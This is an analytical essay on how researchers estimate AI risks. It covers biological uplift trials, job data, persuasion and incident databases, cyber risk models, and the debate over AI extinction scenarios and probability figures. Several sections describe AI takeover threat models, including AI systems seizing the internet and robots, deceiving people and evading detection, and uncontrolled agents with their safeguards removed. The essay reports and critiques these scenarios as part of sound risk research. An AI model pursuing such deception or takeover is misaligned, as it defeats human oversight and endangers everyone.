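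Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups would probably be due to AI rather than to differences in talent or motivation. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

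The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and at nearly every intermediate stage, more of its members got that far. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and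 participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by.

This is much stronger evidence than an expert's guess, and it also helps analysts interpret the benchmarks. AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but they did not help many more novices finish the work. An analyst who relied on the test scores alone might have expected a much larger effect.

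The trial still covers only a small part of the risk of a biological attack. Hong and colleagues measured how well novices did in a laboratory already equipped for them. They did not study how many people want to carry out an attack, whether those people could get the materials, or what would happen after a release. Trained scientists might also benefit from AI more or less than novices do. The trial used AI models from the summer of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. To estimate the risk today, an analyst would have to extrapolate from the trial or repeat it, and developers would probably release better models before the new results came out.

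### Jobs and wages

Economists have much better records, because employers count their workers and pay them every month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American firms. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026.

Payroll records do not show which jobs AI could do, so the researchers combined them with measures of exposure. One measure uses ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how susceptible the tasks in each occupation are to automation by language models. Another uses data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, and separates requests in which Claude does the work for someone from requests in which it helps them do it. Exposure is a judgement about tasks, so it does not by itself show that anyone will lose a job. Employment in a highly exposed occupation may even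 grow if AI makes its workers more productive and customers want more of what they produce.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The researchers report this as a gap of 19%, because a group that shrank from 100 workers to 89 is 19% smaller than one that grew from 100 to 110.

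Nearly half of that 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the rest comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The figure therefore does not mean that AI has put 19% of young workers out of a job. Very little of the adjustment has come through pay. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

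One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is. The two groups of occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. A sample of firms that use one payroll company and survived the whole period may not represent the economy.

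Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether more young people were out of work. Using a national household survey, they compared unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant rise, even when they included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

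These findings can all be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hotel adds to the gap in exposed occupations but not to unemployment. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a modest effect. Economists still disagree about a few percentage points in one age group, even though they have monthly records of millions of workers.

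The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Economists could compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but the adopters may have been growing faster or planning to cut staff anyway. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people at random, which economists cannot do with a whole labour market.

Payroll data also cannot show what would happen if AI became much better at most jobs. To estimate this, economists use growth models, which are equations that link a country's output to its workers, machines and technology. A simple version estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. In an invented example, if AI saves 30% of the cost on a tenth of all work, productivity rises by about 3%, and if it saves the same percentage on half of all work, productivity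 rises by about 15%. Two economists can therefore use the same equation and produce very different forecasts because they assume AI will affect different shares of work.

Employment forecasts need a further assumption about demand. Suppose AI lets every translator do twice as much work. The industry would need 25% fewer translators if customers ordered 50% more translation, but 50% more translators if they ordered three times as much. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Much of this dispute is about whether people will keep finding work that machines cannot do as well or as cheaply.

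After earlier waves of technology, people remained in work and real wages rose, which supports optimism about the economic effects of AI. But each of those technologies could do only some of the things people can do. If AI can eventually do nearly all of them, earlier waves may be the wrong reference class, and data about tractors or computers cannot settle whether they are. Economists who forecast the effects of full automation therefore face some of the same uncertainty as people who forecast extinction, though they have better data on the years leading up to it.

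The six-step method would be of little help in analysing disruption to the labour market, where effects spread and build up over time. Murray and colleagues designed it for harms that follow a definite sequence of events and do not claim that it works for this kind of disruption. They think it could work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. A method that suits one ordinary risk may not suit another, so it would be odd to expect one to fit existential risk without changes.

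### Persuasion, reliance and reported incidents

Researchers can study persuasion with experiments. They typically ask people for their views on a subject, show some of them a text written by AI and others a text written by a person, and then ask again. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, in such experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. They add that real manipulation campaigns using AI have occurred but are not yet widespread.

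An experiment of this kind measures what happens when people read the message. In real life most people may never see it, or may hear the opposite from someone they trust more. To estimate the effect of a campaign, an analyst has to combine the experimental result with an assumption about how many people the message reaches. As a hypothetical example, if a message changes the minds of 5 in 100 people who read it, and 2% of voters read it, it changes the mind of one voter in a thousand. In a real case, the share of voters who read it would often be the less certain number. An election result is a poor check on the estimate, because many other things influence how people vote and there is no second election without the campaign to compare it with.

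Researchers study reliance on AI in a similar way. They can give people a task with advice from an AI system, make some of the advice wrong and count how often people follow it anyway. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that AI tools encourage it and that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. Experiments that last an hour or a few weeks can show that people make worse decisions in that time, but not how using AI every day since childhood affects someone, because nobody has yet used it for that long.

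Cause and effect are especially hard to separate with AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. These apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. The apps may have made these users lonelier, or people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to the apps.

To study harm outside experiments, analysts depend heavily on collections of reports such as the AI Incident Database. An entry is good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and the collection can alert people to new kinds, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating how often they happen. Jackson and colleagues warn of biases in what people report, including developers' tendency to publicise successes and not failures. Reports often leave out which AI system or capability was involved, and it can be hard to tell whether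 the AI or a person was mainly responsible.

A change in reporting can look like a change in risk. If 1,000 people a year suffer a certain kind of AI fraud and 5% of the cases reach a database, it gains 50 entries that year. If journalists take an interest and 10% of the cases reach it the following year, it gains 100, although the fraud is no more common. The database also does not show how many people used the same technology without harm, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Murray and colleagues judged incident reports about AI too scarce for their statistical work and used benchmarks instead.

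Some societal harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in all video, may never appear in such a database because they lack the specific date and victim that a single fake video has. Surveys can measure whether people say they trust the news, but if trust falls, researchers still have to work out how much of the change is due to AI and how much to politics or the news itself. There is also no agreed way to express the damage. The cyber models put everything into dollars, which makes sense for a ransom payment but much less for a widespread loss of trust.

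### When a whole country could be affected

Security analysts can assess risk most reliably for attacks that happen often. They cannot calculate from past attacks how often a cyberattack would leave an entire country without electricity or water for weeks, because the precedents are smaller, such as the attack in December 2015 that cut off power in part of western Ukraine for several hours.

Two of the nine cyber models concern critical infrastructure, one for small facilities and one for large ones. In both, skilled attackers break into an organisation's office computers and move from there to the systems that control its machinery. The models cover individual facilities, not a whole country, and count only economic damage, though Murray and colleagues recognise that attacks on infrastructure could kill people. All the estimates of how AI would help the attackers come from simulated experts,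 and one human expert reviewed them for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to use AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are, which is a particular concern when there are few real cases to correct their judgements.

Averages are another problem, because very rare events can dominate them. In another invented example, 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average cost is about $11 million, and about 91% of it comes from the worst attack. An analyst with records of 300 attacks would have a 74% chance of seeing none that large, and might conclude that the average is $1 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind. They ask experts how uncertain they are about the average, not how bad the worst case could be, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

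Multiplying a baseline frequency doesn't work for a kind of attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If the baseline contains no such attacks, doubling or tripling their number still gives zero, so an expert has to supply an absolute figure instead. Murray and colleagues say that analysts would need a different approach for attacks that nobody has imagined yet.

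Governments plan for extreme events despite these gaps. Touzet and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid with broad bands of likelihood and impact. Planners can use these bands to compare risks without precise estimates, but someone still has to judge which band a risk belongs in. For biological weapons, the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common attacks have been, but it is less informative about a future in which AI makes the weapons easier to produce.

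*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic and existential risks as coming mainly from tests of AI capabilities and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure. The same description would fit the evidence on how AI could help attackers disable a country's infrastructure. Anyone who rejects an estimate of extinction risk only because it rests on expert judgement should therefore also reject estimates of the risk of the worst cyberattacks, and few people want governments to stop estimating those risks.

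A better criticism of extinction estimates is how much they rely on judgement. Analysts estimating the risk that hackers cause a national blackout can draw on many past network break-ins, occasional power cuts and engineers' knowledge of how long a grid takes to restart, but they have to guess how these events would combine on a scale nobody has seen. Estimating the risk of human extinction involves the same kind of guess, and also requires estimating the chance of steps that have never happened at any scale.

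## Describing a path to extinction in concrete terms

To estimate the chance of steps that have never happened, analysts first have to specify them. In September 2026, Scribner asked how exactly AI would kill everyone and reported that experts worry people could turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. These two paths narrow the subject, but they are too broad for anyone to estimate a probability or plan a defence.

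Security analysts describe an attack with a threat model, which sets out an actor, a means, a series of steps and the defences that fail. In a ransomware attack, for example, a criminal gang emails a fake invoice to a clerk at a small company. The clerk opens it, the gang locks the company's files, and the company pays because it kept no separate backups. A critic can dispute any part of this description. A scenario for human extinction needs the same parts, plus an explanation of why nobody survives anywhere.

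### An undefined hazard

Critics complain that extinction scenarios lack these parts. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a common formula for risk:

R = H × E × V

*H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* (exposure) is the value of what the hazard threatens, and *V* (vulnerability) is how badly the hazard would damage it. If 10,000 people live behind a dike, the chance of a flood each year is 1 in 1,000, and a flood would kill 1 in 100 of them, the risk is 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 0.1 deaths per year, or an average of one death every ten years.

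For human extinction, the exposure is clearly everyone alive and everyone who would have lived after them. Benthall finds the other two terms harder to specify. Benthall argues that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and that when someone describes a way for people to die, the direct hazard is something else, such as an engineered virus or nuclear weapons. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for other sciences, and Benthall knows of no AI safety researchers who have settled it. If such a virus is possible, people might eventually make it without AI. Benthall therefore thinks that anyone who takes the danger seriously should call for better public health institutions and for laws that deter people from making such viruses by any method.

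Benthall is right about where the evidence has to come from, but a risk analysis can still include indirect causes. Dutch engineers study the storms that push water over the dikes, although the direct cause of death in a flood is drowning. If AI caused a dangerous virus to arrive thirty years earlier, the world would have thirty fewer years to prepare vaccines. AI could also enable more people to make the virus, which would increase the chance that one of them does. In both cases AI raises *H*, and security analysts already carry out uplift studies designed to estimate such effects.

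The formula is harder to apply when AI itself is the adversary. Benthall cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Hinton's remark doesn't describe the steps by which AI would cause extinction. Benthall suggests questions that would help to identify them, such as how easily people could sabotage the machines' supply of energy and components, and who would pay to run an AI system while it was taking over.

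In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tries to specify which technology is dangerous. He starts with agents, which are ordinary computer programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. Millions of software developers use them without serious trouble. He thinks the danger comes from agents with four further properties: they have hacking tools, their language model's safeguards have been removed, few or no checks limit what they can do, and they run unsupervised for long periods and keep trying however often they fail. He thinks AI companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of expected revenue.

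This describes a hazard much better than "AI" does, but it may not be the hazard Hubinger had in mind. Newport says only that Hubinger was "likely" referring to these agents, and Hubinger's post was about superintelligence. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that the idea of AI improving itself lets people discuss science fiction without getting into technical details. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

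If Newport is right that superintelligence cannot exist, no scenario that depends on it can happen. But his claim is itself a forecast about technology, and he gives only brief reasons for it, mainly that language models have uneven abilities and that making them larger will not be enough. His objection also does not apply to scenarios in which people use less advanced AI to kill.

### Five classes of killing

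*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to answer people who ask "But how?". Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort such events into five classes by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They wrote a story for each class.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
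|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels; most of the remaining people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets retaliate against one another until the fighting becomes a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases deadly pathogens |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack on humanity in a simulated world, then carry it out |
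| AI | AI systems take over the internet and many robots, win a war, and later use the survivors as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman say that the five classes are exhaustive, meaning that any omnicide belongs to at least one of them. This is true, mostly because they first divide omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill, so any that do not fit the four intentional classes go into the unintentional one. A list can be complete in this way even if some of its classes contain nothing that could happen.

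The classes also cover only killing. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe but not omnicide. They define "intentional" broadly, borrowing a rule from murder law under which someone who sets out to kill one person and kills many is guilty of murdering them all. A government that only wants to defend its border can therefore commit intentional omnicide, even if nobody involved wanted humanity to die out.

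The story about institutions is fairly concrete. By 2029, robotics companies own fleets of robots that can mine materials and build more robots. Governments feel threatened but cannot agree on laws, and the companies' employees become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. One company destroys foreign spy drones and counterattacks without permission. Its own government sends in the police, and the company responds with a secret cyberattack. When the government discovers who did it, it uses military force. Fighting breaks out between companies and governments around the world. Another company then secretly develops pathogens and a vaccine for its staff. When the government attacks another firm, the company releases the pathogens from drones and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months.

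The story's actors have motives, the means are clear, and some defences fail for stated reasons. For example, the weapons programme escapes detection because robots build and run the laboratory. The ending is much less detailed. The story does not explain why people in remote places cannot isolate themselves, and the company's vaccinated employees would presumably survive, so the enormous catastrophe it describes might not be extinction.

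Three of the other stories have the same problem. The drone war kills "almost all" humans, the attack by individuals kills "most or all", and in the unintentional story most of the remaining people die. Only the story about AI's own intentions plainly ends with nobody left. The attack by individuals is also the least concrete, because the attackers solve every problem in the simulation and the reader never learns what the problems or solutions were.

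### RAND's test of three methods

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied what these stories leave vague. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, was published in May 2025. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

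They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so they looked for one in three areas.

Vermeer's team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

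Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but that communities would isolate themselves and AI would have to find and kill them some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report could neither establish that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

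**Changing the climate** came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but adds that AI's part in bringing it about is unclear.

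The researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died

They think an AI system that lacked even one of the four would fail. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

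Much of this is ordinary scientific work. Researchers can measure or calculate the number of warheads, the warming effect of a gas and the amount needed, although nobody has observed human extinction. Benthall asks for this kind of evidence from other fields. The evidence is much weaker on whether an AI system could hide a huge chemical programme from inspectors, because that depends on the abilities of both the system and the inspectors.

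The three methods might also be more effective together than separately, so ruling out extinction by each one alone does not rule it out for a combination. The report notes that a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A small population that survived one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

RAND's findings also conflict with one of Critch and Tsimerman's classes. The report says that extinction by its three methods is implausible unless someone deliberately tries to cause it, whereas in the unintentional story people starve because machines take their farmland. Both could be right, since losing farmland was not one of RAND's methods. But RAND's point about survivors still applies, because the story does not explain why a few thousand people could not live by fishing or hunting where the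 machines had no use for the land.

### Losing to a better chess player

RAND's approach assumes that researchers can list the methods an AI system might use. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity, rejected that assumption in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It saw no reason for advanced AI to limit itself to three methods, and doubted that researchers could predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are.

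Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) describes the institute as probably the first organised group devoted to preventing AI from destroying the world. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human interests. They therefore believe that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

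Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the demand for details with a comparison to chess. A beginner playing a champion can confidently predict defeat but not the moves that will decide the game, because anyone who could find those moves would be as good as the champion. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

The analogy shows that failing to think of a way for AI to kill people does not prove that they are safe. A reader's comment on the Observatory's article partly answers this by arguing that even a superhuman AI system would have a limited set of tools, and that someone who says RAND missed a method ought to be able to suggest one. Physical limits do not depend on intelligence, so RAND's estimates of ash and farmland would still hold.

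The chess prediction is also based on a lot of data. Players have ratings based on their past games, and under the standard formula a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in every 11 games. There is no comparable record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence from which to calculate the odds.

Chess players also start with equal forces. A champion left with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well they play. People now control the power stations, factories and armies, and an AI system would have to gain control of enough of them before greater intelligence could decide the result. RAND's second and fourth conditions therefore have some force even against an opponent whose plans nobody can predict. If governments and companies put AI in charge of those things, it would start with much more of the control it needs.

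Losing to AI, unlike losing at chess, could mean several things. The Observatory argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its nine million people, or about 0.01%. Once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. This is a good criticism of RAND for considering only direct attempts to kill everyone. But the Dutch regained their freedom five years later because other countries kept fighting, so an AI system would have to permanently defeat or subdue the whole world. It would also need a reason to kill people who had already surrendered.

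*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on a computer science blog, accepts that a cunning AI system determined to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require AI to have feelings, since a chess program has none and still plays as though it wants to win. But programmers gave the chess program that goal, so Yudkowsky and Soares need more than the chess analogy to show that a superintelligence would have a goal that conflicts with human survival.

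Gowers once relied on a similar objection. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The recording never came out, and Gowers suspects this was partly because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. He now describes the debate as layers, with the objections that first come to mind at the bottom, the usual replies above them, and replies to those replies above that. He writes that his own objections came from the bottom layer.

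For years Gowers had worried more about climate change and had avoided reading about extinction, partly because he feared he would feel obliged to do something about it. When he finally read the book, it took him less than a day, and he thought it was better than he had expected. He had planned to base his post on Critch and Tsimerman's stories, but it became mainly a response to Yudkowsky and Soares. His account is a good reason to give the subject more than five minutes' thought, but a mathematician's change of mind is not evidence about what AI will do.

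Yudkowsky's record is a reason for caution about confident predictions. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) reports that he once claimed nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small machines and materials, would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari also says that someone who is overconfident and repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A failed prediction does not refute a new argument, but it does make the author's confidence a weaker reason to accept the conclusion.

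### Why detail makes a story less likely

Critics ask for more detail, but every detail that might turn out to be false makes a story less probable. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanoid robots will be common in big cities by 2030, and a 10% chance that, if they are, some countries will grant them legal rights by then. The chance of both is 2%. A story that includes both may still feel more believable than one with robots alone, because the second event helps the reader imagine what the first would lead to.

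In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although relations could break down for many reasons besides an invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

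Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story includes many specific details. Companies routinely use language models for business correspondence by 2026, humanoid robots become common from 2027, people argue over robots' rights by 2028 or 2029, and unionised robots join the workforce in 2030. The chance that all of this happens on schedule and then leads to mass starvation is tiny. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities rather than forecasts, so the low probability does not refute them, but finding a story gripping is not a reason to think it likely.

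Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a class of events because every detailed story about it is very unlikely, even though the class as a whole can be fairly likely. Suppose 200 different stories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming true, and no two can happen together. The chance that one of them will come true is 2%. The robots in the unintentional story could arrive ten years late, or never gain legal rights, and machines might still take over the farmland. Dutch engineers avoid this problem by giving a probability to a whole group of similar floods rather than to one exact sequence of events.

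To do the same for extinction, an analyst would have to show that there are many different routes and that at least some have a meaningful chance of happening. Repeating a route with different dates and company names doesn't strengthen the case, and neither does adding one that fails for a physical reason, as RAND thinks nuclear war does. The chance of a route nobody has described would go in the extra row that Kaplan and Garrick added to their table. The chess analogy is a reason to take that row seriously, but it gives no way to estimate the probability.

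Some people avoid the conjunction problem by describing almost no route to extinction. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Richard Chappell argues that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that people should not neglect a credible danger like this. With so few premises, the argument has far fewer ways to be wrong than a detailed scenario. But the 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of extinction, and the argument doesn't identify a particular weakness that engineers or officials could fix.

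A scenario can also describe the beginning in detail and leave the end open. RAND has run a crisis exercise in which participants advise the American president during a cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies, armed forces and societies, and nobody knows their motives. The participants must still recommend a response, which they can do without deciding whether the crisis would end in extinction.

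## Giving a probability to an event without precedent

Players in RAND's crisis exercise never have to say how likely extinction is, but Hubinger and others have published figures. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". If both remarks are true, many other figures are not unreasonable either.

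The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. They start from the premise that stating a probability doesn't make it credible. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should do the same for AI. They then argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement.

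Car insurers can predict a new customer's accident rate well from the past accident rate of similar drivers, who form the reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested three reference classes: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main things a forecaster needs to know.

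**A reliable theory** can supply a probability when there are no past cases. Anyone who knows what is in a pack of cards can calculate that the chance of drawing an ace is 4 in 52 without having seen a card drawn. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is doubtful, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

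The only remaining basis for a probability is **personal judgement**, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue is guesswork unless it is supported by past cases or a theory. Forecasters' estimates of existential risk from AI differ by a factor of 100 or more, and their track records on other questions are not enough to determine whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates, though they do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

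### The asteroid comparison

Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept probability estimates for one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. If impacts of a certain energy happened once a year, and impacts ten times as powerful were always ten times as rare, an impact a million times as powerful would happen about once in a million years. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests around the world.

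This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whose course does not change when people publish a forecast. The risk from AI, however, depends on what companies and governments do next. A reader of the essay pointed out that analysts can calculate the asteroid risk as if nobody will intervene, and then decide whether to intervene. AI has no obvious baseline without intervention, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

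Still, asteroids are an unusually easy case. The calculation Narayanan and Kapoor describe only covers ruined harvests, so someone would have to judge separately whether anyone would survive the famine.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writing that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They also distinguished uncertainty about facts that are already fixed from uncertainty about events that have yet to unfold. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course or not, and better measurements later settled the matter. Whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade is not yet determined, so no measurement can settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show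 that it is zero. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems cause disaster by pursuing aims nobody intended, in this group along with YR4.

A speculative risk can have a well-founded probability. Astronomers had one for the asteroid YR4 while the risk was still speculative, because they had telescopes and the laws of motion. The objection to putting probabilities on existential risk from AI therefore still depends on the lack of past cases and theory, and calling the risk speculative adds little to it.

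In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for stronger justification when governments restrict AI to prevent harms that have not yet happened, but they do not withdraw the argument about probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also announced a book on their general view of AI, planned for 2027.

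### How different AI is from past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. No two drivers are identical, and an insurer's estimate might shift by 20% if it used a different set of past accidents. Political events are harder to estimate. When people feared in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested several classes to which a Greek exit could belong, including failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements, but each could give a different rate.

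A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of comparison cases can matter for AI. If an event has not happened in any of *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next one. Suppose one analyst treats AI as another invention and counts 9,998 earlier inventions, none of which caused extinction. The rule then gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that AI will. Another analyst counts only inventions that could conceivably have killed everyone, finds eight, and gets 1 in 10. Both counts are hypothetical, but real analysts would face the same choice, and history does not show which inventions AI most resembles.

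This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the published figures. But if the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, there is no clear point at which a probability stops making sense. The estimate becomes less precise, and an honest analyst might have to give a range as wide as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities from experts. But the engineers had much more direct evidence than anyone has about superintelligence, because they had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and knew how cold affected the rubber.

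### Stating a belief as a number

On the Bayesian view, probabilities are subjective, like the Dutch flood figures, and people revise them as evidence arrives, so an event doesn't have to be repeatable to have a probability. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this view in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), partly because numbers are clearer than words. For example, people are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but percentages can show that Andromeda is less likely, since only that trip would require entirely new science.

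Alexander also argues that a probability need not show how much someone knows. A person would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to one they suspect is biased without knowing which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask.

The two coins are equivalent for a single bet, but they differ once evidence comes in. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start, the chance for the other coin rises to 11 in 12, or about 92%. A government deciding whether to pay for research into a 10% chance of extinction needs to know whether that figure is like the fair coin's 50% or the other coin's, because research can change the second kind a great deal and the first hardly at all.

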